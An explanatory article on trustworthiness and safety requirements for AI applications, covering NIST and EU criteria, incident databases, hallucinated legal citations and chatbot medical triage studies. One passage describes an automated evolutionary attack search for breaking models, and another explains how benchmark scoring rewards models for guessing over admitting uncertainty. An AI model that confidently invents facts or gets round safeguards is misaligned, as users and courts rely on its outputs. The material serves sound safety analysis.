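# Trustworthiness and safety requirements for AI applications as risks appear in use

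## What does it mean to require an AI application to be trustworthy and safe?

An AI application is a product or service that uses an AI model to do part of its work. The application also includes the interface, the data, the safeguards and the people who operate it. Examples include chatbots, image generators, driverless taxis and software that helps doctors with diagnoses. Since at least 2019, governments, standards bodies and researchers have asked for AI applications to be trustworthy and safe. They largely agree on what the two words should cover, but applying them to a particular product is harder.

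In a hypothetical case, a shop that sells household appliances puts a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions. A customer asks whether she can plug her new portable heater into an extension lead. The chatbot tells her she can, although the heater's manual warns against it because the lead can overheat.

### Models, applications and the organisations behind them

The chatbot contains a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce likely continuations of any text it receives. A software company has added written instructions, a search function that looks through the shop's product manuals, a filter for offensive language and a chat window. The AI company and the software company are both developers, organisations that build AI models or applications. The shop is the deployer, the organisation that puts the application to use. A deployer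 could also be a hospital, a court or a bank.

The wrong answer could have started with any of them. The model may have produced a plausible sentence with no basis in the manual. The search function may have fetched the manual for a different heater, or the shop may have uploaded an old version. Even a thorough test of the language model alone would not have caught the wrong manual. RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the body that convenes British academic research on responsible AI, argues for judging the trustworthiness of the whole system because different organisations build its components. This division also makes it harder to settle who is responsible for a failure.

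The wrong answer is a hazard as soon as it appears on the screen, because it is a condition or event that could plausibly lead to harm. If the extension lead catches fire, the event becomes an incident, which means that an AI system caused or contributed to harm, even though the customer and her lead also played a part. If she smells hot plastic and pulls out the plug in time, it is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. If the shop later lets the chatbot issue refunds and send emails, the chatbot becomes an agent, an AI system that takes actions rather than only producing text or images. Its mistakes can then take effect without a customer acting on them.

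### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, whether or not the system deserves it, while trustworthiness consists of the properties that justify relying on it. Either can exist without the other. The customer who plugged in the heater without opening the manual trusted a chatbot that was not trustworthy on electrical safety. Another customer may disbelieve a correct answer about delivery times because a different company's chatbot once misled him. A developer can often increase trust by giving a chatbot a friendlier tone, but this doesn't make its answers more accurate.

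RAi UK describes trust as contextual and changeable, so people may trust a system in one domain but not in another, depending on how well they understand its limits. Language models make those limits hard to see. They can sound highly human and then fail in ways that no human would, which leaves users with the wrong expectations.

*Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) argues that trust is a moral relationship between people, with the AI system as a go-between. It rejects the idea that trustworthiness is a property, and holds that no certificate can create trust. The paper draws on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others. On this account, a company can adopt every recommended principle without changing how it treats anyone, and people who have experienced surveillance or discrimination may have good reason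 to distrust a system that formally complies.

This is persuasive about trust but less so about trustworthiness in the narrower sense, because whether the chatbot's answer agrees with the manual is a factual question that does not depend on anyone's relationship with the shop. Someone still has to choose which facts to check. Amugongo and colleagues recommend that developers involve the affected communities throughout a system's life and document whom they consulted, and this advice applies directly to that choice.

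### Safety and security

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes its definition of safety from an international standard. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines a safe system as one that does not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. A claim that a system is safe therefore covers only the conditions defined. The shop's chatbot might be safe for questions in English about products in the current catalogue, but that would not show whether it is safe for questions in Polish or about a heater that the shop stopped selling in 2019.

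Security means protecting a system against unauthorised access and use. A secure system keeps its information confidential, keeps its data and functions intact, and stays available to the people entitled to use it. The heater answer is a safety failure with no attacker involved. It would be a security failure if the chatbot gave out another customer's address in reply to a stranger's cleverly worded message. A security failure can also cause a safety failure. For example, an intruder who alters the manuals in the shop's database can make the chatbot give dangerous advice to everyone who asks. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin that uses the US government's new abbreviation for AI, similarly distinguishes cyberattacks on AI systems from harms caused by misuse, malfunction or unintended actions.

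"AI safety" is also the name of a broader research field. Rough (2026) reports in *AI safety*, a briefing for the UK Parliament, that the British government defines the term as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. Some of the field concentrates on catastrophic risks from future systems. Rough also describes a disagreement that matters for products already on sale. Technical work has typically tried to make systems reliable, secure and obedient to instructions, and has often evaluated them in research settings before release. Other researchers reply that safety depends on where and how people use a system as well as on what the model can do. The heater case favours the second view, at least for applications, because the same sentence from the same model would have been harmless if the customer had asked about a desk lamp.

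### Two lists of what trustworthiness includes

Two lists of properties have become standard references. The first comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent group appointed by the European Commission. After a public consultation that drew more than 500 comments, the group concluded in its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and it set out seven requirements. NIST published its own list in January 2023 as part of a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The table matches the two lists as closely as possible and illustrates each row with an example from the shop's chatbot.

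| European Commission guidelines | Nearest NIST characteristics | What it could mean for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | None of its own; human intervention comes under safety and reliability | A customer can reach a member of staff, who can correct the answer |
| Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient | Answers agree with the manuals, and the service fails without causing harm |
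| Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced | One customer never sees another's orders |
| Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | The customer knows that she is talking to a machine and can see which manual the answer came from |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | The service works as well for a blind customer as for a sighted one |
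| Societal and environmental well-being | None of its own | The operator keeps track of the energy that the service consumes |
| Accountability | Accountable and transparent | Someone answers for mistakes and puts them right |

The lists from NIST and the European group both include safety, security, privacy, transparency, fairness and accountability, and both go well beyond accuracy. NIST splits the European group's single technical requirement into three characteristics, and it treats validity and reliability as the base for the others. The European group lists human oversight and the good of society as separate requirements, but NIST does not.

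The American document also covers conflicts between the characteristics on its list in more detail. NIST warns that improving one characteristic can weaken another, and that meeting them one at a time does not make a system trustworthy. For example, when data are sparse, a technique that protects privacy can make a system less accurate. An analysis can show that such a trade-off exists but not how to resolve it, which NIST says depends on the values at stake in each setting.

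NIST has added to its framework since 2023 and is now revising it. The overview page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* lists a companion profile, released in July 2024, for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. A year later the White House told NIST to revise the framework itself to eliminate references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to the online edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a slide deck from March, still listed the revised framework as future work.

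The characteristics remain in use in the meantime. In April 2026, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a NIST profile for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, that will address the characteristics as the framework defines them. After a presidential order of 29 September 2026, NIST began to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" on the web page of its *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program*, although, as Dickey notes in *AI by any other name*, the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. The revision could have more effect than the renaming, because two of the topics that the White House wants removed, diversity and climate, are close to two of the seven European requirements. The two lists may therefore end up further apart than they were in 2023.

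### Principles, requirements and safeguards

Most of the seven items that the European group calls requirements are closer to principles. "Be fair," for example, states a worthwhile goal but leaves open what would count as a failure. In engineering, a requirement states what a system must or must not do, precisely enough for someone to check. One requirement for the chatbot could be that its share of correct answers to questions in Spanish is no more than two percentage points below its share for questions in English. Anyone with a set of test questions and an answer key can check this.

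A safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or limits harm. To meet the language requirement, the developer might add Spanish manuals to the search function. For electrical safety, it might block any answer that is not based on a passage from the right manual and pass the question to staff. Having a safeguard does not guarantee that the requirement is met. The shop could install the block and still give dangerous advice because the block misses questions with spelling mistakes. Rough points out more generally that the filters in commercial AI systems are not infallible.

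Developers can rarely require perfection, so they also need an acceptance threshold, which is the highest failure rate at which a system may be released, stated with a level of statistical confidence. The shop might accept at most 1 dangerous answer in 10,000 questions about electrical products, with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher. NIST leaves the choice of both measures and thresholds to human judgement, and people can reasonably disagree. A chatbot that passed every electrical question to the staff would easily meet the threshold, but it would be of little use to customers who wanted an answer outside working hours. Once developers have evidence that the system meets its requirements, they may have to convince a buyer or a regulator. The evidence and argument they present to people outside the development team are called assurance.

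Much of the difficulty lies in turning principles into requirements. In *Bridging the AI Trustworthiness Gap between Functions and Norms*, Di Scala, Lathouwers and van Bekkum (2025) write that software developers struggled to comply with Europe's data protection law, partly because they could not relate its norms to technical decisions, and expect newer rules on AI to cause the same trouble.

Di Scala and colleagues propose a shared vocabulary in which a developer describes what each component does and links that function to the principles it helps or harms. For example, a component that recommends products may support robustness by behaving consistently but harm fairness by favouring items that are already popular. The vocabulary would help a developer see which principles a design choice affects, but it would not supply figures such as the two percentage points or the 1 in 10,000. Di Scala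 and colleagues also say that it should not serve as a stamp of approval. Writing good requirements takes separate methods, and turning them into legal duties is a further step.

### Why use reveals risks that tests miss

Even if the software company writes precise requirements, builds safeguards and passes its tests, some risks will still appear only after release. In the definition NIST adopts, validation means confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for "a specific intended use", but customers don't have to keep to that use.

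People will ask a shop's chatbot for help with homework, for medical advice after an electric shock, or for comfort late at night, because its language model can produce an answer to all of these. Engineers have made good progress in checking narrower automated systems by defining an operational design domain, the specific conditions in which a system can operate safely. A delivery robot, for example, might be allowed to drive only on pavements and in dry weather. RAi UK observes that this approach fits general-purpose models badly, because their range of possible uses is vast and unpredictable.

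A failure that testing is likely to miss can happen every day once an AI application is widely used. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. A very large service with 10 million conversations a day would then give about 100 dangerous answers a day, or about 36,500 a year. If the developer had tested 10,000 conversations from the same mix before release, the chance of finding no dangerous answers would have been (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 90%.

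A larger test would help with failures that are merely rare, but much less with hostile users. An attacker tries one wording after another until something works, and others can then copy it. The slides in NIST's update describe a system that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the agency, built to imitate this behaviour. It uses an evolutionary search, which keeps the more successful attacks and varies them, to measure how much effort it takes to break a given model. The center concluded that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models withstand attackers who adapt.

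Conditions also change after testing. The shop starts selling a heater with a different plug, a manufacturer withdraws a manual, or the AI company replaces the model with a newer version, and last spring's test results no longer describe the product as it is now used. NIST lists changing data among the differences between AI and traditional software, because the changes can be large and unexpected and their effect on a system hard to understand. The usual remedy is post-release monitoring, which means collecting and reviewing evidence about how a system behaves once people use it. Sheh and Stanley give the example of an AI system that monitors plants and facilities, which someone monitors in turn to detect when its surroundings move outside the range in which its operators have verified it. RAi UK found that organisations often deploy systems without a clear plan for continuous evaluation.

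People also adjust how they use a system, and a test that scores only the answers does not measure this. Suppose a chatbot is wrong about electrical safety once in 100 answers. Customers have learned to be wary of it, and only 10% act on an answer without checking, so 1 answer in 1,000 is both wrong and acted upon. The developer then reduces the error rate to 1 in 500. Customers notice the improvement, and 90% now act without checking, so the share of answers that are wrong and acted upon rises to 1.8 in 1,000. These figures are invented and real customers may be more careful, but they show how a more accurate chatbot can put more people at risk.

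## What do the incident records show, and what do they miss?

A developer that monitors a released system can keep what it finds to itself. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, found that developers and users report too few incidents. People outside the company therefore depend largely on journalism to learn which risks have appeared in use. Three public records organise these news reports: the AI Incident Database, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, and a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mainly high-income countries.

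### How editors and software build the records

The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, follows the example of similar databases in aviation and computer security. It collects harms and near harms from AI systems in real use. Anyone can submit a published report. Human editors decide whether AI played a large enough part, and they combine all the reports about one event into a single numbered entry. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics about AI, reports that this manual work produces higher-quality records. The manual work also slows additions and biases the database towards English-language media and highly visible events.

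An entry records what someone has published, which is often an allegation. Most titles added in 2026 contain "reportedly", "allegedly" or "purportedly", and some entries rest on claims in lawsuits. A newspaper report may not establish whether an AI system was involved in the way the entry describes.

The MIT tracker uses a language model to sort the database's entries by cause, type of risk, severity of harm and the risk level they would have under the EU AI Act, Europe's main law on AI. It collects no incidents of its own. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small check on this sorting. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified 10 incidents, then agreed on an answer for each. The researchers compared eight language models' classifications with those answers.

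For ratings that have a natural order, such as severity, they used a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Disagreements are weighted by the square of the distance between the two ratings, so a 1 and a 4 count nine times as much as a 1 and a 2. The two reviewers' agreement was only 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on the legal risk level. Several models did at least as well on severity, but the reviewers' own agreement there was low. On the legal risk level, four of the eight models scored below zero. After the researchers clarified the instructions, one model matched or beat the human level on every classification, but this test used the same 10 incidents the researchers had used to improve the instructions. The tracker's severity ratings need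 particular caution because even careful readers of the same reports disagree about them.

The OECD's monitor works without editors. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it starts from a commercial news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same event. A small language model discards AI-related events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The models then classify the individual articles, and each event gets the most common label among its articles. Another model compares each new event with the 10 most similar ones already in the monitor and checks whether they belong together.

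The software attaches new articles to an event for only four days, so if a story returns to the news months later, for example because a victim sues, the monitor is likely to record it again as a separate event.

Some of the automated labels are doubtful. In November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed an attempted fraud in Greece as an incident. Criminals had imitated a daughter's voice but got no money from her parents. The monitor also listed a Microsoft outage as an incident, although the company denied that AI had caused it. It labelled as an AI hazard a report that the head of a military robot company had borrowed company money to buy a home.

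### The counts and the groups

Stanford HAI reports 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The yearly total stayed below 100 until 2022. The OECD, which scans the news automatically, counts far more, with an average of 326 incidents a month over six months and a peak of 435 in January 2026. It replaced its classification method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older events since then, so comparisons across that date mix two methods until it finishes.

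The AI Incident Database has kept growing in 2026. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025), part of a series by one of the database's editors, covers 101 new entries from August to October 2025. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for November to January covers 108. The database added another 109 entries from February to April 2026 and 148 from May to July. By mid-November, its numbering had reached 1828, 210 past the July cutoff.

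The table compares the batches for February to April and May to July 2026. The groups come from Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for each period, with minor differences in wording made consistent. The row for agents and cybersecurity combines two groups from the earlier batch.

| Group | February–April 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 22 | 27 |
| Political and geopolitical influence | 16 | 25 |
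| Errors in legal filings, journalism and other formal records | 10 | 19 |
| Robotaxis, robots and other physical systems | 7 | 18 |
| Synthetic sexual images and related abuse | 11 | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 12 |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or other personal risks | 9 | 11 |
| Agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse | 12 | 11 |
| Policing, civil rights and decisions by institutions | 7 | 8 |
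| Pricing, employment and profiling | No separate group | 5 |
| Gambling and exploitation of behaviour | 3 | No separate group |
| Total | 109 | 148 |

Fabricated images, video and voices appear in several of these groups. They are most common in the four groups covering scams, political influence, sexual abuse, and privacy and reputation, which together make up 76 of the 148 entries in the later batch.

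The MIT tracker's figures for the whole database are consistent with this. It reports that about half of all incidents had an intentional cause, that malicious actors form the largest risk category, and that making deepfake video is the most common purpose of the AI systems involved. A better search through the shop's manuals could have prevented the wrong answer about the heater, but a more reliable video generator would not protect the victim of a deepfake scam, because the generator already does what its user wants. Developers therefore need requirements about both errors and what a system must refuse to do for a competent user with bad intentions.

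Only 2% of the entries in the MIT tracker concern harm before deployment. This is mostly because the database collects harms from deployed systems, and newspapers rarely report faults that developers find and repair before release. The figure therefore doesn't prove that testing misses nearly all faults. Even if testing caught 99 of every 100, almost all the entries would still concern deployed systems.

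### Which themes gain and lose attention

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. Some themes' shares grow over time, some rise and fall, and others decline.

A theme's share of reports can fall while the number of reports about it rises. If privacy accounted for 30 of 100 reports one year and 45 of 300 the next, its share would halve even though the number of privacy reports rose by 50%.

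In the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Booth (2026) used the MIT classifications to describe changes in the number of reports. Reports of malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022. Reports of harm from people's interactions with chatbots, including delusion, rose in 2025, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell. Before 2023, driverless cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the most frequently reported systems. Since then, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those three combined.

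The fall in discrimination reports is hard to interpret. A person who sees a deepfake of herself can show it to a reporter, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that software scored her. One entry from the summer of 2026 concerns an allegation that hiring tools secretly scored applicants. Reports could also fall while discrimination becomes more common, if journalists turn to newer and more visible subjects.

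### What decides whether a harm gets an entry

The database also depends on what its staff look into. Atherton warns that concentrations in the batch from May to July partly reflect this, and that readers should not treat them as measures of how often harm occurs. Reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo prompted Atherton to search the local press and work backwards in time. Judging by their titles, 14 of the 25 entries on political influence concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Without them, the group would have shrunk from 16 entries to 11 instead of growing to 25.

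Five consecutive entries on physical systems, numbers 1537 to 1541, form a similar cluster. They concern robotaxi events that took place between February 2025 and January 2026, before the period in which the editors added them. The rise from 7 to 18 entries on physical systems is therefore weak evidence that robots and robotaxis became more dangerous during the summer of 2026.

This late collection also changes the yearly totals. More than 30 of the 148 entries from May to July concern events dated 2025, so the figure of 362 for that year is already out of date. Stanford HAI notes that the database's records for earlier years are still being updated and published totals may not match the live ones.

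Much harm never gets an entry. Atherton told Booth that entries have risen partly because of greater media scrutiny. Journalists cover only some of the events, and people submit only some of that coverage to the database. The OECD expects its monitor to include only some of the world's incidents and hazards, and it plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. The EU and California require developers to report certain incidents to the authorities, but Booth notes that this covers only the most serious or safety-critical ones.

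Near misses are probably among the most poorly recorded incidents, because an accident that did not happen makes a poor news story. The database does hold a few, including one in which an alert that was reportedly AI-generated prompted a potentially inappropriate treatment for a dialysis patient, and a clinician stepped in. Hospitals may see many such cases that journalists never hear about. Gradual harms are also easy to miss. Simon Mylius, one of the researchers behind the MIT tracker, told Booth that losses of privacy or rights can look minor in each event but add up to significant harm.

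Recorded incidents vary greatly in size, but each adds one to the total. In one entry from summer 2026, scammers sent a Florida couple a fake image of their missing puppy and demanded a vet's fee. In another, the chat platform Discord's automated moderation reportedly wrongly banned more than 8,000 users. AI applications could therefore harm more people in a year with fewer entries.

The records are also a poor guide to which company's products are safest. Booth reports that the large AI companies appear most often, as their market share would suggest. The developer is unknown in more than a third of the incidents since 2023. For example, a scam victim can usually name the platform that showed the advertisement but not the software that produced it.

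### Why a higher count need not mean a higher rate

An aviation authority can divide accidents by flights. None of the three AI records counts conversations, images or robotaxi journeys, so none can give a rate of harm per use. How far this matters becomes clearer when the yearly number of entries, *N*, is broken into parts:

*N* = *U* × *c* × *h* × *p*

Here *U* is the number of users, *c* is how often each of them uses AI, *h* is the share of uses that cause harm, and *p* is the chance that a harmful event is recorded. Only *h* measures how dangerous a typical use is.

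The number of entries rose by 55%, from 233 to 362. Meanwhile, Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from a third in 2024 to about half in February 2026. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits* gives Pew's figures as 33% and 49%, a rise of 48%. If that growth stands in for growth in *U*, entries per user rose by only about 5%, because 1.55 ÷ 1.48 ≈ 1.05. Slightly closer attention from the press could account for that.

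The result also depends on how heavily people use chatbots. If each user had 50% more conversations than before, the number of entries per conversation would have fallen by about 30%. But if journalists had also lost interest in chatbot stories and covered a smaller share of the harm, the true rate of harm per conversation could still have risen. The counts are consistent with either possibility.

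The two series do not match closely enough to support more than an illustration:

- The incident totals compare one calendar year with the next, while more than a year separates Pew's two surveys. Growth in users over exactly one year was probably smaller than 48%, which would make the rise in entries per user larger than 5%.
- Pew surveyed American adults about chatbots. The database covers the whole world and includes robotaxis, facial recognition and hiring software.
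- Pew changed its question. In 2024 it asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, and it put the question only to those who had heard at least a little about chatbots.
- Many victims are not users. Someone who loses money to a cloned voice may never have opened a chatbot.

Another possible denominator, available from the OECD's data, is the total volume of AI news. *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), a conference presentation about the monitor, found that the number of reported incidents was increasing but that their share of all AI-related events remained stable. The monitor's own page states that incidents have fallen as a share of AI news. Using this denominator helps correct for growth in AI coverage but not for how much AI is used. More stories about chip factories and stock prices, for example, would lower the share of incidents without making any application safer.

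Surveys can provide another kind of denominator because they also count organisations without incidents. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey asked business leaders in several regions, though not in China, whether their organisations had experienced AI incidents. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% said yes. Among the organisations with incidents, the share reporting three to five rose from 30% to 50%, while the share reporting one or two fell from 42% to 29%.

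The steady 8% and the 55% rise in the database can both be accurate because they measure different things. An organisation can report only the incidents it notices and is willing to admit. Much of the database consists of cases it would have no reason to report, such as a deepfake used to rob a pensioner in her home.

Mylius is working with the AI Incident Database on ways to interpret its noisy data with methods from disease surveillance. Epidemiologists face a similar problem when more testing raises the number of known cases. They can combine case reports with random samples of the population, but no comparable sample of AI conversations is publicly available.

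### Finding kinds of failure

The records are more useful for discovering how AI applications can fail than for estimating how often they do. One well-documented event is enough to show that a failure is possible, even if nobody knows how often the application was used. Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026) argue in *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, on the AI Incident Database blog, that incident data become more valuable when people use them to prevent a recurrence.

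The developer of the appliance shop's chatbot could search the entries for systems that serve customers. One concerns an automated phone line at Washington state's Department of Licensing, which reportedly failed to serve callers in Spanish when they requested it. Another concerns a support bot at Meta that reportedly let strangers take over well-known Instagram accounts. The first is a reason to test the whole service in Spanish, including the menus and the handover to staff as well as the accuracy of the answers. The second is a reason to verify a customer's identity before the chatbot can change an address or issue a refund.

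If the records had no entry about portable heaters, that would be weak evidence that no harm had occurred, because much harm never reaches the press. Press reports also usually lack the technical detail needed to show which component failed, so the developer would still have to work out how the same thing could happen in the shop's own system and measure how often it does.

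## How have wrong or harmful AI outputs hurt people?

Court orders, medical studies and lawsuits often include details that press reports leave out, such as what a system produced and who relied on it without checking. Readers can use these details to trace how an output led to harm and which requirement might have prevented it. Some of the evidence is much stronger than the rest. Judges have examined many AI-invented citations one by one, while the best-known accounts of chatbots and suicide come from bereaved parents who sued the developers.

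### Invented facts in formal records

Language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute them to how developers train and test models. In the first stage of training, a model learns patterns from a huge body of text. It can learn spelling well because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday doesn't follow from anything else, so to know it, the model must have seen the date and retained it. Legal citations are similar, because nothing about a drug case explains why the decision starts on page 975 of volume 715.

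Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, prove a lower limit on such errors. They imagine a quiz in which half the statements are true and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. A model takes the quiz by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above a set cut-off. The limit is then:

*g* ≥ 2*q* − *V*/*E* − *δ*

Here *g* is the share of false statements among those the model generates, and *q* is its share of wrong answers in the quiz. *V* and *E* are the numbers of valid statements and plausible errors, and *δ* measures the error in the model's probabilities, which is usually small after the first stage. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so *V*/*E* is tiny. If a person's birthday wasn't in the training text, the model can do no better than chance in the quiz, so *q* is about one half and *g* is close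 to 1. This means nearly every birthday it generates will be wrong. For the same reason, if 20% of birthdays occur exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from the first stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a chance *p* of guessing right gains *p* points on average by guessing and none by abstaining. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would gain *p* − (1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only when *p* is above one half. Kalai and colleagues therefore want developers to change the scoring of the main benchmarks, because a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

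The consequences are easiest to see in court. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, then stood by them when the judge questioned them. Their $5,000 fine became a standard warning to the profession, but other lawyers, including some at large firms, kept filing AI-invented decisions.

In May 2025 a special master of the US District Court for the Central District of California, a retired judge handling an evidence dispute, ordered two law firms to pay $31,100 for submitting briefs that contained AI errors. The firms represented a woman suing her insurer. A lawyer at one firm had used AI tools to write an outline and sent it to the other firm, K&L Gates, whose lawyers put it into a brief without knowing where it came from. Nobody checked the citations. About 9 of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited authorities did not exist. When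 the special master asked about two citations he couldn't find, the lawyers removed those two and resubmitted the brief with about half a dozen other AI errors. He wrote that the invented decisions had at first persuaded him and had almost ended up in a judicial order. He struck out the briefs and denied the client the evidence she had asked for, although she had no part in the mistake.

False output is also a problem with AI tools built for legal work. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a case before the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, a lawyer filed two briefs he had drafted with CoCounsel, the AI tool of the legal database Westlaw. The briefs cited real authorities but attributed to them three quotations that appear in none of them. They also claimed that an earlier court had reversed a heavier sentence that it had actually upheld. The judges became suspicious partly because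 the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They removed the lawyer, refused to pay him and ordered new briefs, which delayed the appeal of a defendant who could not afford his own lawyer. Tools like CoCounsel search a database before they answer, which should reduce invention, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. Those products have changed since, but the *Farris* briefs show that false quotations can still end up in court filings.

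Even law firms with detailed rules on AI have submitted AI errors to courts. Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious Wall Street firm, apologised to a bankruptcy judge in April 2026 for a motion with around three dozen errors, including clerical ones that the firm did not attribute to AI. Opposing lawyers found the errors, according to the ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*. Mukunda (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype*, reports that the firm's lawyers had not followed its AI policy and that a second review also missed the errors. Another large firm, Gordon Rees, paid more than $55,000 in legal fees over invented cases. A judge then reprimanded the lawyer responsible but did not sanction the firm, according to the ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm won't be sanctioned for hallucinated cases after paying attorney fees*.

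Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has the largest collection of these cases. It held 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, and a few in which AI use was unconfirmed. Many of the people involved had no lawyer. Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

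Charlotin's quarterly counts fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then to 376. He told Robert that the decline was largely due to better models and that he did not consider hallucinations a major problem, given how few cases there were. But in February, Elrod (2026), the chief judge of another federal appeals court, had written in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that the problem was getting worse. She fined a lawyer $2,500 for a brief with 16 fabricated quotations. She also noted that errors now are often false quotations from real cases, which are harder to spot than cases that don't exist.

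The later figures support Charlotin's view, though not decisively. Courts issue decisions months after the filing, about five months in the *Fletcher* case, so a low summer count in the database partly reflects what lawyers filed in the spring. If the remaining errors are subtler, judges will also miss more of them, and the count could fall faster than the number of errors.

Invented references also appear in scientific papers, where no opposing lawyer checks the citations. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to match 111 million references from 2.5 million papers with large publication databases. Even before ChatGPT, some references failed to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the excess over that earlier rate. By August 2025, the excess had reached 1.91% of references in a collection of social science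 and law papers, and between 0.21% and 0.39% in three other collections. They estimate 146,932 invented references for 2025 across the four collections.

Most of the affected papers contain only a few invented references among many real ones, which makes them hard to notice. Zhao and colleagues compared the preprints of 2,241 biology papers with their journal versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. That figure probably includes some ordinary mistakes, because the method cannot distinguish them from invented references in individual cases. It still suggests that journals seldom check whether references exist.

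An AI application that drafts formal documents should therefore cite only sources it has retrieved and quote them exactly. Software can check both requirements. Neither check would have caught the claim in the *Farris* briefs about the reversed sentence, because someone had to read the earlier decision to see that its outcome was the opposite of what the briefs claimed.

### Health advice

A person with a headache may ask a chatbot whether to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance. Doctors call this triage, or sorting by urgency. The chatbot can underrate an emergency or send someone to hospital unnecessarily. Its advice also depends on what the person describes, and someone without medical training may leave out the most important symptom.

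*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports an experiment that measured the harm from this dependence. Researchers asked 1,298 adults in the UK to handle medical scenarios as if at home. The researchers had written ten scenarios, and three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work with one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to use whatever help they would normally use. Participants then chose one of five options, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered.

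When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose correctly in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the people without a model. Newer models would probably score higher on their own, but the size of the gap is the more lasting result. Testing a chatbot's medical knowledge without patients can make it look far more useful than it is.

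OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a product made for health questions, in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes the first independent evaluation of its safety, published the following month. Doctors wrote 60 patient stories across 21 areas of medicine. The researchers presented each story in 16 variations, collected 960 responses, and compared the advice with the urgency levels that three doctors had assigned. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that the product underrated the urgency of 52% of true emergencies and overrated the urgency of 65% of non-urgent cases. It did well on cases between those two levels.

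According to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*, the product recognised textbook emergencies such as a stroke or a severe allergic reaction, but it advised patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes, or with failing lungs, to see someone within 24 to 48 hours. The patients were fictional, so the study shows what the product advised but not how the advice affected real people. The 960 responses came from only 60 stories, and the figure for emergencies depends on even fewer medical problems, so a different selection could have produced a noticeably different percentage.

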